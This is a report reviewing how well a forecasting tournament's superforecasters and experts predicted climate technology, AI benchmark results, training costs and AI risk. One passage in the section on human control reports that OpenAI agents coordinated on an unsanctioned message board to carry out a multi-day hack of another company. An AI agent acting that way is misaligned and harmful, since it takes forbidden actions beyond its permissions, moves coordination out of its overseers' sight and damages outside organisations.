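Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could explain a difference that small. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

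Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both algorithms take a purely outside view, since they use no knowledge of how a technology works. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. These results give some support to starting from historical data, at least for questions where such data exist.

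Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

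Presuming that the boldest predictions about a new technology are usually wrong therefore worked well for hydrogen and carbon capture. It worked badly for AI, where both groups expected too little progress and the experts, who expected more, came closer. A reference class of "new technologies" that includes both cases is too broad to help much.

### Four surprises in AI

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on tests. Three were the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

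| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Neither group thought any of these outcomes more likely than not. The difference between them is a little surprising, because their median forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030 were so similar. Perhaps the experts had similar best guesses but thought very fast progress more likely than the superforecasters did.

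The four results are far from independent, because language models drove all of them. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all four, whether their reasons were good or bad. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the last column, and what happened would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four results amount to a single piece of evidence, a fairer ratio is their geometric mean, about three.

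Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses the benchmark forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned. It reports that the Hypermind forecasters, whom it calls superforecasters, underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. This is not a fully independent replication, because Steinhardt's benchmarks, like the tournament's, included MATH and MMLU.

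FRI divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the short-range questions and compared their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecast risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The accuracy score covered all the resolved questions, so it partly measured how well people predicted things like the cost of hydrogen. Someone could be excellent at that and know nothing useful about AI. A score for AI alone would mostly show who had been optimistic about language models in 2022, because there were only a few AI questions and they were closely related.

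Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey that focused on AI. Its respondents were largely junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast for 2025 was mostly about right on benchmarks related to AI research. So people who are very worried about AI can also forecast its progress well, but the survey had too few unworried respondents to show that worry goes with accuracy.

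More forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought an affirmation unlikely.

### The price of the largest training run

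Participants also forecast how much anyone would spend on computing power for a single AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that, according to a leak, OpenAI had already spent $63 million training GPT-4.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and released it the following March. The superforecasters' median was therefore already too low when they submitted their final forecasts. Hadshar notes that participants did not mention that the most expensive systems might be unreleased, although the question counted those too. At the growth rate implied by the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050, spending would have reached $63 million in about 2032.

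Some participants also took their base rates for the price of computing from old data and, without realising it, predicted that future prices would be higher than current ones. The outside view is hard to use in a fast-moving field because it needs up-to-date records, and companies keep the most recent ones secret.

Extending a trend was safer than applying a modest multiplier to an old figure, but only if the forecaster picked the right trend. Ajeya Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and in 2023 the highest known cost was less than a tenth of that. The older trend that team 341 discussed would have overshot by far more. The experts' median of about $65 million looks accurate compared with GPT-4's training cost, though the question had two more years to run, during which someone could spend more.

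### The record of overpromised AI

In 2022, participants could point to about 75 years of people predicting powerful AI too early. That record is now a much weaker guide to what AI can do.

One measure is an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The original chart by METR, an evaluation organisation, showed time horizons doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, adding tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

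The exact time horizons are uncertain because they depend on how METR timed the people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

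AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, about 28 years before the median date.

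Todd also compared personal forecasts with outcomes. As a member of FRI's expert panel in 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 94% by September. Progress had sped up in 2024, but nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The error arose partly because the new trend continued. Most forecasters also expected AI to need until the end of 2026 to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it did so in April.

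In 2022, McCluskey believed that the AI industry had gone from overstating its progress to understating it, but he couldn't prove it. He has turned out to be largely right about capability. The main exception was the industry's leaders. Todd judged that they were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. A sensible forecaster would still allow up to three times as long as the leaders promise, but wouldn't dismiss their predictions.

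The old record may be a better guide to how far success on tests carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI to check benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing.

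METR's own results are similarly uneven. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Such training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as it does when a researcher chooses a new direction.

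Team 343 recorded the view that AI could master one field after another without becoming general. That remains possible given these results, but AI has now mastered some fields that most researchers expected it to need decades to master, so forecasters should be wary of naming another ability that AI will lack.

### Economic effects, attacks and human control

The comparison with the internet fits the outcomes so far. Todd reports that AI had produced no large effects on economic growth or employment by October 2026. But most forecasters expected this, including people who thought AGI likely by 2030, so it does little to show who was right about the longer run. AI has also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics without yet noticeably changing economic growth, so it would have been wrong to infer from slow growth that AI's abilities were improving slowly.

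Team 341 expected attacks on computer systems to slow or even reverse AI's development. The evidence so far counts against this, since time horizons have kept doubling. But the team was thinking of attacks on AGI itself, so the argument could still apply later.

Some participants expected people to keep AI under close control, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described OpenAI agents that had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of another company. The optimists on team 337 could answer that they had predicted regulation once AI became a risk, and that a failure like this would prompt it. That reply is fair for now, but it would become less convincing if serious failures continued and control did not improve.

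### Whether AI arrives and whether it kills

The comparisons about mass death and human survival remain untested. No AI has killed anything close to a tenth of humanity, but almost everyone in the tournament expected that none would have by now. The superforecasters and the experts both gave median forecasts well below 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, so reaching that year without one would hardly favour the superforecasters.

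No one can check whether people in the Sahara or on remote islands would outlast an AI disaster unless one happens. The megafauna comparison cannot be checked yet either, because it concerns what a newcomer does once it dominates the planet, and present AI systems do not dominate it.

AI has improved faster than the superforecasters expected, but that doesn't show the experts were right about extinction. As Astral Codex Ten explained in 2023, most participants already thought AGI would arrive by 2100, and they disagreed mainly about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. Faster progress bears much more on whether AGI will arrive by 2100 than on whether it would cause a catastrophe.

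In the postmortem survey, the superforecasters' medians were a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if it arrived. If a superforecaster with those views became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk of extinction through AGI would rise from 0.13% to 1%. An AI expert who started from the experts' medians and became equally certain would go from 1.2% to 6%, which is still six times the superforecaster's new estimate.

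Faster progress could also change the second number. Superforecasters seem to have expected most of the danger from AGI after this century, since their median rose to 3% for a 2200 deadline. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, some of that danger should come before 2100 instead. A superforecaster who reasoned this way might forecast between 1% and 3% without becoming more pessimistic about AGI itself.

An earlier arrival of advanced AI also leaves less time to prepare, which makes it more dangerous if researchers need decades to learn how to make such AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Astral Codex Ten accepted that someone could make this argument, but doubted that people who put the risk at 0.4% had it in mind.

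Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have taken faster AI progress as a reason for alarm. Their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and July 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The same proportional increase would have raised the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13% to about 5%. But Metaculus attracts many people who already worry about existential risk, and because the new estimate is also a forecast, it can't show whether the increase was justified.
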